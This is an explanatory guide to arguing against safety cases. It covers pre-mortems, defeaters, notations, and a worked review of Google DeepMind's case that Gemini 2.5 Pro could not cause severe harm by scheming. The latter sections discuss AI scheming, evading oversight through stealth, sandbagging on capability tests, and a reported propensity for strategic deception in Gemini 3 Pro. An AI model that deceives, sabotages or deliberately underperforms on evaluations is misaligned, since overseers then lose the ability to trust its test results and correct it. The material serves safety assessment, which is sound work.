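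The doubts at QNX came from the company's own staff, and an outside team would need to interview the staff to get the same benefit. The team should ask about particular occasions and make clear that minor worries are welcome. For the pump, the team would ask "When did a patient last go home without training?" rather than "Do nurses train every patient?"

A list of keywords can help when ideas run out. Following an international standard, QNX's engineers structure their brainstorming about hazards around words such as "none", "less", "too early" and "too late". Hobbs told Embedded that he had thought the standard fairly useless until an assessor made the company apply it. For the pump, someone might use "none" to ask what happens if the cartridge runs out while the patient is asleep, and "too late" to ask what happens if an alarm sounds after the patient has lost consciousness.

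### From a story to a testable claim

A story is useful to a counter-case when it gives the team something to check. Hobbs told Embedded about a German car company whose self-driving cars had learned to drive perfectly around a test track. When the company built an identical track elsewhere, the cars could not get around it, because they had learned to turn at particular advertising hoardings and the new track had different adverts. If someone had imagined this failure beforehand, the company could have tested for it by moving the adverts on the original track and sending the cars round again.

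Most stories take more work. Suppose the pump's manufacturer wants an AI agent to read messages from patients. The agent must send urgent medical messages straight to a nurse and put everything else in a queue for the next working day. The safety case claims that the agent will pass on at least 99% of urgent messages. As evidence, it cites a trial in which nurses wrote 1,000 urgent messages, each about a single medical problem, and the agent passed on 996. (The example and its figures are invented.)

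During a pre-mortem, a member of the opposing team writes the following story. On a Friday evening a patient complained about a late delivery and mentioned in her last sentence that she had been shaky and confused since lunch. The agent filed her message as a delivery complaint. By the time someone read it on Monday, she was in a coma.

The team should first turn this story into a claim that contradicts the safety case: in routine use, the agent will miss more than 1% of urgent messages because it overlooks symptoms in messages that are mainly about something else. The team should then work out what must be true for the story to happen, and what evidence would count for or against each condition.

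| Condition | Evidence that would support it | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Many urgent messages are mainly about something else | Old messages from before the agent, when staff read everything | Only one or two in every hundred urgent messages are like this |
| The agent often overlooks symptoms in such messages | A trial using real messages of this kind | The agent passes on every message in the trial |
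| Nobody else notices in time | Staff rotas and records of how long messages wait | A nurse already checks the queue every hour |

The counter-claim depends only on the conditions about the messages and the agent. To argue that a patient will be harmed, the team must also show that nobody will notice the mistake in time.

Suppose the old messages show that 20% of urgent messages are mainly about something else, and that the agent misses 0.4% of the rest, as it did in the nurses' trial. Its overall miss rate will then exceed 1% if it misses more than 3.4% of the urgent messages that are mainly about something else, since 20% of 3.4% plus 80% of 0.4% is 1%.

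The team can now design a test that could prove its claim wrong, by giving the agent 100 real mixed messages that staff had judged urgent. If the agent forwards all 100, the team should withdraw the claim, because an agent that missed 3.4% or more of such messages would have at most about a 3% chance of forwarding them all. If the agent misses ten, the estimated overall miss rate is 2.3%, and the safety case's claim is probably false. If it misses one or two, the result is inconclusive, and the team would need to test more messages.

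The team should write down these thresholds before running the test. People trying to prove that a system is unsafe can suffer from confirmation bias too, and after the test they would be tempted to treat two misses as enough to prove their case.

Even if no one runs the test, the story has some value as an undercutting defeater, because it gives a reason to doubt that messages about a single medical problem can show how the agent will handle the messages patients actually send. A test with ten misses would provide a rebutting defeater.

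The story could also be true without refuting the safety case. If only 2% of urgent messages are mixed and the agent misses a tenth of those, the overall miss rate is about 0.6%, which is within the limit. Some patients would still be hurt, and the team could argue in a separate counter-case that the limit is too generous.

### Which stories to drop

A good session will produce more stories than anyone can investigate, many of them variations on a single failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) groups two incidents together if the same concrete measure would detect or prevent both, and "be more careful" does not count. Suppose the manufacturer could add a program that searches every message for English words describing symptoms. It would flag messages from both the patient who complained about a delivery and one who mentioned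 her symptoms in a question about a bill, so the team can merge their stories. It would miss a patient who wrote in Polish, so that story should stay separate.

The same rule helps with vague stories. "The company did not test the agent properly" could be said after almost any accident, so the team should replace it with the specific fault that better testing would have found, or drop it if nobody can name one.

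Some stories fail a simple factual check. If a story requires the agent to change a patient's dose, the team can discard it once someone has confirmed that the agent has no access to the pump's settings. The team should also discard a story if no possible finding would count against it, such as one in which the agent fails in a way that nobody could ever detect. Stories that the team could test with more time or better access belong on a list of open questions.

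Vivid detail makes a story more memorable but less likely to be true, because each added detail is another condition that has to be met. If a story depends on five independent conditions, each with an even chance of being met, the chance that all five are met is about 3%. The team should remove any detail that the harm does not depend on, such as the patient's message arriving on a Friday or concerning a delivery.

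The team shouldn't drop a story just because it is improbable. In the Embedded interview, Hobbs gives the example of an aircraft landing on the road in front of a self-driving car. Hardly any car will ever encounter this, but over ten years some car will. The team should therefore multiply the chance of a failure by the number of opportunities for it. If something goes wrong with one message in 100,000 and patients send two million messages a year, it will happen about twenty times a year.

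## Writing the objections as a structured argument

By now the opposing team has counter-claims and evidence for some of them. It still has to show which part of the safety case each counter-claim contradicts, and leave room for the developers to answer. Safety engineers have several notations for this, which are easier to follow once the dispute has been explained in words.

### One objection and its answers

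The example is again the pump manufacturer's AI agent, which sorts patients' messages. The new figures are also invented. The developers claim that the agent passes on at least 99% of urgent messages, and they cite the trial that used messages written by nurses.

The opposing team's counter-claim is that the agent will miss more than 1% of urgent messages in routine use. Suppose the team has now run its test, and the agent missed ten of the 100 mixed messages. In the company's old records, 20% of urgent messages were mixed. If that share holds and the agent misses 0.4% of the rest, its overall miss rate is about 2.3%.

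The developers reply that the records are out of date. The pump's app now has a button for patients who feel unwell, so fewer of them mention a symptom at the end of a complaint. At the clinic that first tried the button, only 5% of urgent messages were mixed. At that rate, the agent would miss about 0.9% of urgent messages, and the developers' claim would be true.

The opposing team answers that staff at that clinic had shown every patient how to use the button. At the other nineteen clinics, where nobody did this, 15% of last month's urgent messages were mixed, so the overall miss rate is about 1.8%.

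The two sides now agree on almost everything, including how often the agent misses each kind of message. At those rates, the overall miss rate exceeds 1% if more than one urgent message in sixteen is mixed, so the adjudicator only has to find out how common mixed messages are.

### Notations for opposing arguments

Goal Structuring Notation, the box-and-arrow notation that QNX uses, calls a claim a goal and a piece of evidence a solution. Volunteers at the Safety Critical Systems Club (SCSC) maintain the standard. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021) added symbols for objections. The group's slides, *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), connect these symbols with Haddon-Cave's criticism of bias in safety cases.

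A critic draws an objection as a goal or a solution and joins it to its target with a dashed arrow, which means "challenges". The target can be any element of the argument or the link between two elements. To object that the nurses' trial is sound but irrelevant, for example, the critic points the arrow at the link between the trial and the claim. A large cross over an element or a link marks it as defeated. *Dialectic Extension*, a manual page for a program that draws these diagrams, calls the challenging elements "counter-goals" and "counter-solutions".

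In a diagram of the dispute about the agent, the counter-goal "the agent misses more than 1% of urgent messages" challenges the developers' goal. Two counter-solutions, the test on 100 mixed messages and the count from the old records, support the counter-goal. The developers' figure from the first clinic challenges the count from the old records, and the figures from the other nineteen clinics challenge that figure. If the adjudicator sides with the opposing team, the first clinic's figure and the developers' goal each get a cross.

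A cross only records someone's decision. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the standard treats how a defeat spreads to other parts of the argument as "a matter for expert judgement". They prefer fixed rules, which they set out for Assurance 2.0.

In Assurance 2.0, a defeater is a red oval that can point at any part of the argument. It can start as a vague doubt, such as "I think there's something missing here", and the investigation goes underneath it. Every claim is true, false or unsupported. The developers' claim about the agent becomes unsupported as soon as the opposing team registers its counter-claim, even before the team has any evidence. If the figure from the first clinic stands, it shows that the counter-claim is false and restores the developers' claim. The figures from the other clinics make the developers' claim unsupported again.

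These rules effectively place the burden of proof on the developers, who gain nothing by just casting doubt on the counter-claim. If they had pointed out only that 100 messages is a small sample, neither the counter-claim nor their own claim would have been supported.

An ordinary defeater can only cast doubt on its target, not make it false. To prove a claim false, a team has to mark its counter-claim as an "exact defeater", meaning the precise negation of the claim. The counter-claim about the agent qualifies, since an agent that misses more than 1% of urgent messages passes on less than 99% of them. In 2024 the Assurance 2.0 software could not yet track false claims, so engineers would have had to apply this part of the rules by hand.

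Bloomfield and colleagues also warn against replies that only deny an objection. Such a reply just restates the original claim, and the two sides could go on contradicting each other forever. A useful reply attacks something the objection relies on, as the developers did when they questioned the old records.

### Eliminative argumentation

The method behind QNX's 2018 safety case builds the whole argument from doubts. Francis Bacon proposed in 1620 that one can establish a theory by refuting the reasons it might be false. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013) applied this logic to safety arguments in *Eliminative Induction*, using a medical device's keypad as their example.

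They start from the claim that the keypad's markings are unambiguous. Two findings would rebut it: experts reviewing the design might spot an ambiguity, or users might make mistakes because of the markings. In the example, a design review found no ambiguities and the logs showed no user errors. A conventional safety case could stop there, but Goodenough and colleagues go on to ask what might be wrong with this evidence:

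- The experts may have reviewed an old version of the design.
- The review process may have been deficient.
- The logs may be inaccurate.
- There may have been too few trials to expose every ambiguity.
- The users may have been atypical.
- The conditions of use may have been atypical.

They treat the first four doubts as eliminated and the last two as open, and write their confidence in the claim as 4|6, read as "four out of six". This is not a probability, so it doesn't mean the claim is 67% likely to be true.

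The score depends on how finely people divide the doubts. If a reviewer split the doubt about atypical users into separate doubts about children and people with poor eyesight, the score would fall to four out of seven, even though nobody had learned anything new about the keypad. A developer could also raise the score by listing trivial doubts and eliminating them. Goodenough and colleagues pay more attention to the remaining doubts than to the score, because people can then decide whether those doubts deserve more work.

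An opposing team could start with the same remaining doubts and try to confirm them. The author of an eliminative argument, by contrast, raises doubts to remove them, and can decide that one is small enough to accept. For the keypad, the opposing team might ask nurses to enter settings at night while wearing gloves. If the nurses misread the markings, a doubt about the evidence becomes a counterexample to the claim.

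Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023) concede in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* that listing doubts does not by itself remove confirmation bias. Instead of asking whether the sub-claims fully support the top claim, reviewers must now ask whether anyone has missed a doubt.

### Why one sound attack can be enough

Bloomfield and colleagues use a newly installed light to show how the two sides' arguments differ. The light works if the bulb, the switch and the wiring all work, so the positive argument joins its parts with "and". The negative argument joins its parts with "or", because a critic needs to find a fault in only one of the three to show that the light doesn't work.

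This advantage exists only where the system needs the part under attack. Suppose the pump has a software limit and a mechanical stop, and either can prevent an overdose. A team that proves the software limit unreliable still has to deal with the mechanical stop, perhaps by finding one fault that disables both. Yuan and Kelly (2011), in *Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering*, mention the Ariane 5 rocket, whose backup software was a copy of the main software and behaved the same way.

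When every part of a safety case must hold, confidence in the whole can be much lower than confidence in each part. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examines a seven-part fragment of a safety case about AI and cyberattacks. Reaching 95% confidence in the whole fragment requires about 99.3% confidence in each part, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each part, confidence in the whole would be only about 70%.

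Multiplying in this way assumes that the parts are independent. The paper's other method adds up the doubts and gives nearly the same answer, since seven doubts of 0.7% make about 5%. The total doubt can't exceed that sum, however the parts are related. If the parts tend to be true or false together, the total doubt is smaller. The paper also notes that a claim supported by several different arguments might not need such high confidence in each one.

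The same multiplication helps the counter-case. Suppose an opposing team has six independent attacks, each with a 20% chance of being sound, and any sound one would defeat the top claim. The chance that all six fail is 0.8^6, or about 26%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 74%.

### Why weak objections don't add up to a strong one

Attacks on the same system are seldom independent. Suppose all six rely on one set of incident reports, which has a 25% chance of being relevant to the new pump. If the reports are relevant, each attack has an 80% chance of succeeding, and if they aren't, all six fail. Each attack still has a 20% chance of succeeding overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now only about 25%.

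Objections can overlap even when they appear separately in a diagram. Diemert and colleagues illustrate their notation with the argument that it will snow in Vancouver tomorrow because a storm is approaching. Two of their doubts are that the wind may change direction and that the storm may not reach the city. A change of wind is one reason the storm might miss the city, so anyone who treats these doubts as independent counts some of the risk twice.

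The individual probabilities are often unreliable too. For *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, researchers asked 50 copies of a language model how likely each of eight objections to the cyberattack case was to hold up. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%, and the eighth was 19%. If the objections were independent, the chance that at least one held up would be 99.97%. If they overlapped as much as possible, it would be 73%. Both figures depend on estimates from copies of a single model, which are likely to share blind spots. The researchers also expected that further work on the safety case would answer or reduce most of the objections.

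Errors in estimating how likely each objection is to be sound matter most in a long list of weak objections. Thirty independent objections, each with a 5% chance of being sound, give about a 79% chance that at least one is. If the true chance for each is 1%, the combined chance falls to 26%. Few people can reliably tell a 5% objection from a 1% objection, and a team can always think of more objections to add.

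A high total is a good reason to investigate the objections, but not to refuse approval before anyone has investigated them. The team should put its few best objections first and state what would follow if only one of them proved valid. The adjudicator can then base a decision on an objection that somebody has checked.

Several weak pieces of evidence can add up if they support the same counter-claim and come from separate sources. An adjudicator can use likelihood ratios to judge their combined strength. A team might also argue that thirty small mistakes show that the developers are careless, but this is a new counter-claim and needs its own evidence, such as a comparison with the number of mistakes reviewers find in good safety cases.

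### What to record about each objection

Some objections are too vague to check. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) found several in the literature that amounted to "Unless it doesn't work". The researchers drew 16 criteria for documenting an objection, or "defeater", from 46 papers and turned them into a template, the Defeater Card. The card records basic details such as the version, date and status, along with what the defeater disputes, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it arises, and how the developers will deal with it.

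One of their examples concerns a drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight. One claim in the safety case is that the drone reliably identifies nearby hazards by combining radar, a camera and the signals that other aircraft broadcast. The objection on the card is that the drone may switch back and forth between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it when these sensors disagree. The source is an analysis of simulated trials, and data from real flights in the Arizona desert confirmed it. In two of eight test flights, the drone took evasive action late.

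The proposed fix is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun. According to the card, some drones cannot have this fix, and the risk of missing another aircraft remains. With everything on one page, a reader can also see that the fix might help with glare but does nothing about radar clutter, another cause listed on the card.

Gohar and colleagues designed the card mainly to help people maintain and audit a safety case, so it has no separate field for a result that would prove the objection wrong. An opposing team should add one. Its record of the objection to the message-sorting agent might look like this:

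| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Disputed claim | The agent passes on at least 99% of urgent messages |
| Counter-claim | In routine use, it misses more than 1% |
| Source | A story from the opposing team's pre-mortem |
| Evidence | Ten misses in 100 mixed messages; 15% of urgent messages at nineteen clinics were mixed |
| Weakest point | The clinics' figures cover only one month |
| What would answer it | A longer count showing that fewer than one urgent message in sixteen is mixed, or a new version of the agent that does well on fresh mixed messages |
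| Consequence if it succeeds | The claim is false for this version; the team still has to show that patients would be harmed |

A partial answer may be enough for some decisions, and the team can specify this in advance. Diemert and colleagues give the example of a concern that sorting software has a defect. Satisfactory code inspections and unit tests would together give moderate confidence that it has none, and adding a mathematical proof would give high confidence. The two sides should agree on such a scale before the results arrive, as they should with the thresholds for a test.

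A list of common types of defeater can help the team notice what it has overlooked. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts published examples into seven categories. The table pairs one of the paper's drone examples from each category with a similar objection to the message-sorting agent.

| Category | Drone example | Possible objection to the agent |
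|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | The drone is safe because its last 100 flights went well | The developers infer that the agent is safe from an absence of complaints |
| Context | Strong wind drains the battery | A heatwave doubles the number of urgent messages |
| Validity of evidence | Wind tests left out turbulence | The nurses' trial left out mixed messages |
| Requirements | The diagnostics don't check the communications system | Nobody specified what to do with a photograph of a rash |
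| Structure | A short circuit destroys the only transmitter | When the agent is offline, nobody reads the messages |
| Adversaries | Someone jams the drone's communications | Someone floods the nurses with fake emergencies |
| Uncertainty | Random turbulence prevents the drone from avoiding an obstacle | Patients describe the same symptom in unpredictable ways |

The categories come from only six safety arguments in ten papers, and they overlap. Gohar and colleagues warn that people who rely on them may become less creative, so it is best to consult the list after a pre-mortem. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* includes a checklist with AI-specific examples. In one example, the designers of a test assumed that AI systems lack the ability the test is meant to measure. In another, "uplift", the extra help an AI system gives an attacker, has a stricter meaning in the top claims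 than in the claims that support them.

A team can keep good records and still be dishonest about which objections it records. Gohar and colleagues describe "defeater hacking", in which people record minor defeaters and leave out serious ones to make a safety case look robust. An opposing team could do something similar by filling out many cards for trivial objections. Gohar and colleagues leave user studies to future work, so there is no evidence yet that the cards lead to better decisions.

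### Reviewing an argument as a dialogue

Yuan and Kelly, two computer scientists at York, wanted to help reviewers challenge safety arguments as well as record them. They described ten common patterns of safety argument and wrote questions for each that expose its assumptions.

In one pattern, the arguer infers from past records that an event is unlikely in future. The Nimrod safety case used this pattern to classify a fuel leak as "improbable". Yuan and Kelly would test such an argument by asking whether the records are reliable, whether other sources agree, whether the figure deserves its label, whether the future will resemble the past, and whether anyone has modified the system. The Nimrod argument was vulnerable to all five questions. For example, the database may have omitted minor leaks, maintenance staff thought leaks were much more common than the figures suggested, and engineers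 had modified the aircraft for refuelling in flight. Yuan and Kelly suggest that asking these questions might have prevented the accident, though someone would also have had to act on the answers.

They proposed that reviewers and developers conduct such exchanges as a dialogue game. The rules determine which moves each side can make and in what order. Each side has a "commitment store", a record of the statements it has made or accepted.

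In the dispute about the agent, the reviewer might ask where the developers got their 5% figure. The developers answer that it came from one clinic, and that answer goes into their commitment store. If they later present 5% as the figure for all patients, the reviewer can point to the recorded answer and ask them to justify the change. In an ordinary meeting, people could easily forget the earlier answer.

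Yuan and Kelly set out a dialogue model for safety reviews in *Argument-based approach to computer system safety engineering* (2012). The York work later produced a prototype, the Argument Review Tool. Its designers studied five existing dialogue models and created a new one that lets participants ask for information as well as try to persuade each other. Evaluations by people who tried the prototype suggested that the approach was useful. To test whether reviewers find more flaws with the tool, researchers could plant known errors in a safety case and have one group review it with the tool and another without it.

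## A worked case: three counter-cases against a Google DeepMind safety case

In April 2026 Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues applied many of these methods to a frontier AI model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* contains three counter-cases against Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming. A model schemes when it covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend.

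### The safety case

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the safety case in May 2025. They argued that even if the model's aims were bad, it lacked two abilities it would need to do severe harm.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) defines stealth as the ability to get around basic oversight, meaning the ordinary checks people make on a system's work. It defines situational awareness as the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting the model runs in, such as which files it can change. Google expected a model with both abilities to do severe harm mainly by sabotaging code, research or people's decisions.

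The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both basic situational awareness and as much stealth as the most skilled humans have.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If both premises are true, the conclusion must be true. To support the first premise, Phuong and colleagues cited earlier research and compared the model to an employee. They reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill to succeed at sabotage. To support the second, they relied on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

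The words "at least one" make the critic's job harder because a counter-case has to deal with both the stealth tests and the awareness tests, just as it would with the pump's two safeguards against an overdose.

### How the reviewers worked

Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in all. Between them they knew system safety, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, but some had never worked on a safety case. Bloomfield, whose manifesto with Rushby had suggested counter-cases, was one of the authors.

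They worked from public documents. Phuong clarified the top claim before they started, and Google DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Barrett and colleagues contrast this limited contact with how METR, an AI evaluation group, reviewed Anthropic's risk reports.

The counter-cases came at the end of a longer process:

1. The team read about safety cases and Assurance 2.0.
2. Each member read Google DeepMind's case alone and wrote down any doubts.
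3. The team examined the case's scope and purpose. Two members checked its logic, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work.
4. They drew up a model of the system that a company would actually deploy. It had eleven components, including the people who assign and review work, the software that gives the model tools and memory, and the safety monitors. By their account, Google DeepMind had tested only one component, the language model itself.
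5. They brainstormed ways that such a system could cause severe harm and worked out four of them in detail.
6. They weighed the test results and looked for counterexamples to the first premise.
7. They brainstormed possible counter-cases and developed the three most promising.

Many of the final criticisms were already in the notes from the second step, especially in the more experienced members' notes. The reviewers write that if they had been in close contact with the developer, they could have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing. They spent much of their time reconstructing information that Google DeepMind had not published, so a team with better access might find the same flaws in well under four person-months.

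### Reliance on tests

In the first counter-case, the reviewers dispute that the test results can establish the absence of stealth and situational awareness. They make six attacks and consider any one sufficient if it is strong enough.

The reviewers' best objection is to the eleven tests of situational awareness. In nine of them, the model can finish its task only if it realises that it must change a configuration file. The other two involve a broken tool and information in log files, so they count about three distinct tests. Google DeepMind says situational awareness includes knowing facts about language models, using those facts and seeking new information, but it did not argue that the tests covered all three. Most of the tests also take place in a single session, so they would miss awareness that builds up over weeks of use.

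Anyone can check this attack against the published tests, and Google DeepMind could answer it by adding different ones. Later results slightly qualify the attack, because they suggest that the nine similar tests differ in difficulty, even if they measure much the same ability. Google reports that Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, solved three of the eleven tests. Only two of the eleven are about tools and logs, so the model solved at least one of the nine similar tests and failed at least six.

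The reviewers also argue that only two of the five stealth tests give Google DeepMind meaningful support. Several overlap, and one measures persuasion more than stealth. But the reviewers are inconsistent about two of the others. When they weigh the evidence, they say these results hardly favour one explanation over another, yet in the counter-case they count them as weak evidence against Google DeepMind's claim. Google DeepMind could fairly ask which they mean, though two good tests would still be a weak basis for saying that a model could not cause severe harm.

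The reviewers also argue that the model may have done badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If so, its scores show only the least it can do. Google DeepMind had listed this possibility itself. The reviewers add that the safety case is circular, because a model needs some awareness to underperform strategically, and awareness is what the tests are meant to rule out. This is a sound reason to doubt the scores, but the reviewers offer no evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro held back. They also complain that Google DeepMind gave no proof that it didn't, but proof is too much to ask. It would be fairer to ask for evidence that sandbagging was unlikely.

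The reviewers then object that the tests measure what a model does, not what it knows. A model that leaves the configuration file alone may have missed the restriction, or it may have noticed it and done nothing. Google DeepMind could reply that a model that cannot act on what it notices cannot do much harm. That reply works unless the model was holding back, or lacked only a practical skill that its next version might have. The objection therefore adds little to the one about sandbagging.

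The remaining attacks apply to behavioural testing in general. The reviewers write that where a failure could cause severe harm, engineers typically have to demonstrate a failure probability of around one in a billion, and that no known method can do this just by testing a system from the outside. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a billion independent trials, a team would need about three billion trials without a failure.

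However, Google DeepMind was arguing that the model lacked an ability, not estimating a failure rate. It does not take three billion trials to conclude that a person who cannot swim one length of a pool will not swim the English Channel. The reviewers would have to show why an AI model's inability cannot be established in the same way. Their objection would also count against any safety case that rests on behavioural tests, so it is little help in judging this one. They make a stronger point when they note that Google DeepMind relied almost entirely on one kind of evidence and never argued that it was enough.

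The reviewers deny that the tests establish the absence of both abilities, but the safety case needs the absence of only one, so their counter-case doesn't quite address it. Even if the awareness tests are too narrow, the stealth tests might still be good enough. The reviewers can defeat the second premise only if their criticisms of both sets of tests succeed, or if a single objection, such as sandbagging, applies to all the tests. They separately object to the word "or", because a model that cannot work out its situation might be told about it, and they recommend that Google DeepMind show that both abilities are absent.

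### Reliance on human oversight

To show that a scheming model would need exceptional stealth, Google DeepMind used the claim that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". The second counter-case attacks this claim and the comparison between AI systems and employees. It has five premises:

- Google DeepMind does not specify the oversight. It does not explain who reviews the model's work, who can approve an action, or how quickly someone could step in.
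- People have caused severe harm under ordinary oversight, as at the security company CrowdStrike and the trading firm Knight Capital.
- AI systems differ from employees in ways that matter. They work faster and on a larger scale, copies of one model can all make the same mistake, and they may produce more than anyone can review.
- Companies will probably oversee AI less closely than the argument assumes, because checking costs money and people relax as a system builds up a good record.
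- Reviewers get tired, work under time pressure and trust automated output too readily. In one of Google DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.

The lack of detail is the strongest of these premises, since a reader can confirm it from the document. Google DeepMind labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy. Google DeepMind would also find it hard to dismiss the differences between AI systems and employees, because it had listed several of them as possible defeaters.

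The prediction that oversight will be weaker in practice is plausible but needs more evidence, because the reviewers give no figures from Google or any other AI company. They could strengthen it by finding out what share of AI-written code people read, or how many planted errors those readers catch. The only measurements in this counter-case are the percentages for swayed decisions, which come from a test that the reviewers consider poor evidence about stealth.

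### Do CrowdStrike and Knight Capital refute the claim?

Barrett and colleagues put the losses from CrowdStrike's faulty update at $2 billion or more in the UK alone, although the headline of the article they cite gives "up to £2.3bn". On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the company lost more than $460 million.

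Knight Capital lost less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers themselves count as severe, so the incident is not a counterexample. It does show how quickly an error can become expensive.

CrowdStrike's losses were large enough to count as severe harm, and although nobody caused them deliberately, they are a fair counterexample to the top claim in Google DeepMind's diagram. The claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", with no mention of scheming. The reviewers understood the broad wording to be intentional, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. At CrowdStrike, people under ordinary oversight caused severe harm without stealth.

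Most of the text makes a narrower claim, about severe harm through scheming, and supports it by discussing employees who try to sabotage or take over their company. The CrowdStrike outage weakens this claim by showing that checks on a critical system can fail even when nobody is trying to defeat them. It does not refute the claim, because CrowdStrike's engineers were not trying to sabotage or take over their company. The reviewers say the examples "directly pressure" the claim, which is about right.

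To refute the narrower claim, the reviewers need an example of someone of ordinary skill who deliberately got around ordinary oversight and caused severe harm. They mention a better candidate only in passing, a trader at the French bank Société Générale whose concealed bets led to a loss of €4.9 billion in 2008. They would still have to show that hiding the bets did not take exceptional skill, and that the case is a good guide to sabotage by an AI system.

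Even a perfect example would defeat only the half of the argument that concerns stealth. The reviewers accept that deliberate scheming takes some situational awareness, though they found no evidence in the cited research that "basic" awareness is the right threshold. Google DeepMind could therefore save its argument by limiting the top claim to scheming, as the reviewers recommend. The safety case would then not cover a model that causes an outage by mistake.

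Google DeepMind could also deny that the outage was severe. In another paper from 2025, it described severe harms as those "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. Without an agreed threshold, neither side can prove its position on severity.

### Reliance on testing the product alone

In the third counter-case, the reviewers argue that testing a model cannot justify deploying it without evidence about the company's processes and management. They point out that aviation, nuclear power and medical devices all require such evidence. They identify four gaps and consider any one of them enough to undermine confidence in the deployment. The last column of the table lists what might settle each point.

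| Gap | The reviewers' objection | Evidence that would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Control of changes | Results for one version of a model may not hold for the next | A record of each change and the tests repeated after it |
| Integrity of the tests | Nobody independent has verified the testing software, which is itself exposed to a model used inside the company | An outside check of the software and a sample of the results |
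| Governance | Nothing shows that safety staff could overrule commercial pressure | A named person with a veto, and examples of its use |
| Culture and competence | The developers said their human comparison figures needed "a pinch of salt" and called their thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" | Staff qualifications, and cases in which internal criticism changed a decision |

The point about changes is the strongest. The CrowdStrike crash is a better example of it than of failed oversight, because the product had already been validated and a later update caused the crash.

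The point about culture is the weakest, because developers who admit that their thresholds are somewhat arbitrary are being candid, and a company with a poor safety culture might have left that out.

All four gaps are in a published paper. Google may have had controls that the paper did not mention, so the counter-case cannot show that the company lacked them. The counter-case is also weaker if Google did not use the safety case to decide on deployment, because the reviewers held the safety case to the standards for such a decision. Whether Google used it that way is unsettled.

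### What the reviewers did not claim

Barrett and colleagues write that their counter-cases "do not attempt to show that severe harm will occur". They claim only that the safety case does not yet justify a conclusion as strong as the one Google DeepMind stated. They also praise the case as unusually explicit about its structure and weaknesses, and attribute its shortcomings to the state of the field.

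Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply to the counter-cases, so the developer has not publicly tested them. Outsiders can't easily test them either, because the reviewers drew up detailed diagrams for two of the counter-cases but left the diagrams out to save space.

The review also came too late to influence the original decision. Google DeepMind had limited its safety case to Gemini 2.5 Pro and immediate successors within four months, and the review appeared eleven months after the case.

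### Later Google safety documents

Google was still using the argument in November 2025, when it reported that outside testers had found in Gemini 3 Pro "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Its own experts judged that this propensity was very unlikely to cause severe harm in the real world, because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. They based this on the same tests. The model had solved three of the eleven tests for situational awareness and one of the four for stealth.

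Google described this approach to misalignment as exploratory, but it still used the tests to interpret a worrying result, which makes the reviewers' doubts about the tests more important. Google had also run the tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and inferred from general capability checks that the final version would perform similarly. The third counter-case challenges this kind of inference.

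In the September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's rules for managing severe risks, the capability levels for misalignment were for illustration only. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) replaced them with a formal "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness. The new version came out on 17 April, six days before the date on the earliest copy of the review, so it was not a reply to the published paper. It nevertheless addresses some of the same points:

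- Scope: internal deployment now means release to Google employees, and the framework singles out high-risk uses such as building security infrastructure. It still sets no threshold for severe harm.
- Oversight: once a model reaches the tracked level, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk, including the risk from high-risk internal uses, and add safeguards if necessary. It no longer takes for granted that ordinary oversight is enough for such a model.
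- Changes: Google checks whether a new version has gained abilities that would undermine the earlier justification for accepting its risk.
- Governance: an "appropriate governance function" must accept the remaining risk before deployment. The framework does not identify who that is.

The framework does much less to answer the first counter-case. Google will treat a model that reaches none of its capability levels as an acceptable risk, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to severe harm. That judgement depends heavily on whether the tests can detect those capabilities. Google has considered sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, for at least one other risk. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on it in the assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

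Under the 2026 framework, Google requires a safety case only when a model reaches a higher "critical" level. For misalignment, the critical levels concern a model's ability to speed up or automate AI research. A model could therefore reach the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness without Google having to write a safety case. An opposing team would then have to build its counter-case against a risk assessment, if Google shared one with the team.

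## Choosing who argues against the safety case

The outsiders who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case had to reconstruct information that the company's staff already had. Google DeepMind employees would have started with that information, but they would have been criticising their colleagues' work and their employer's product. Anyone choosing an opposing team faces a similar trade-off, because the people who know a system best usually have the most reason to want it approved.

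### Three kinds of independence

In independent verification and validation, people other than the developers check that a system meets its specification and does what its users need. IEEE 1012, a widely used standard for this work, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. All three also matter in independent safety assessment, where an outsider judges a safety case.

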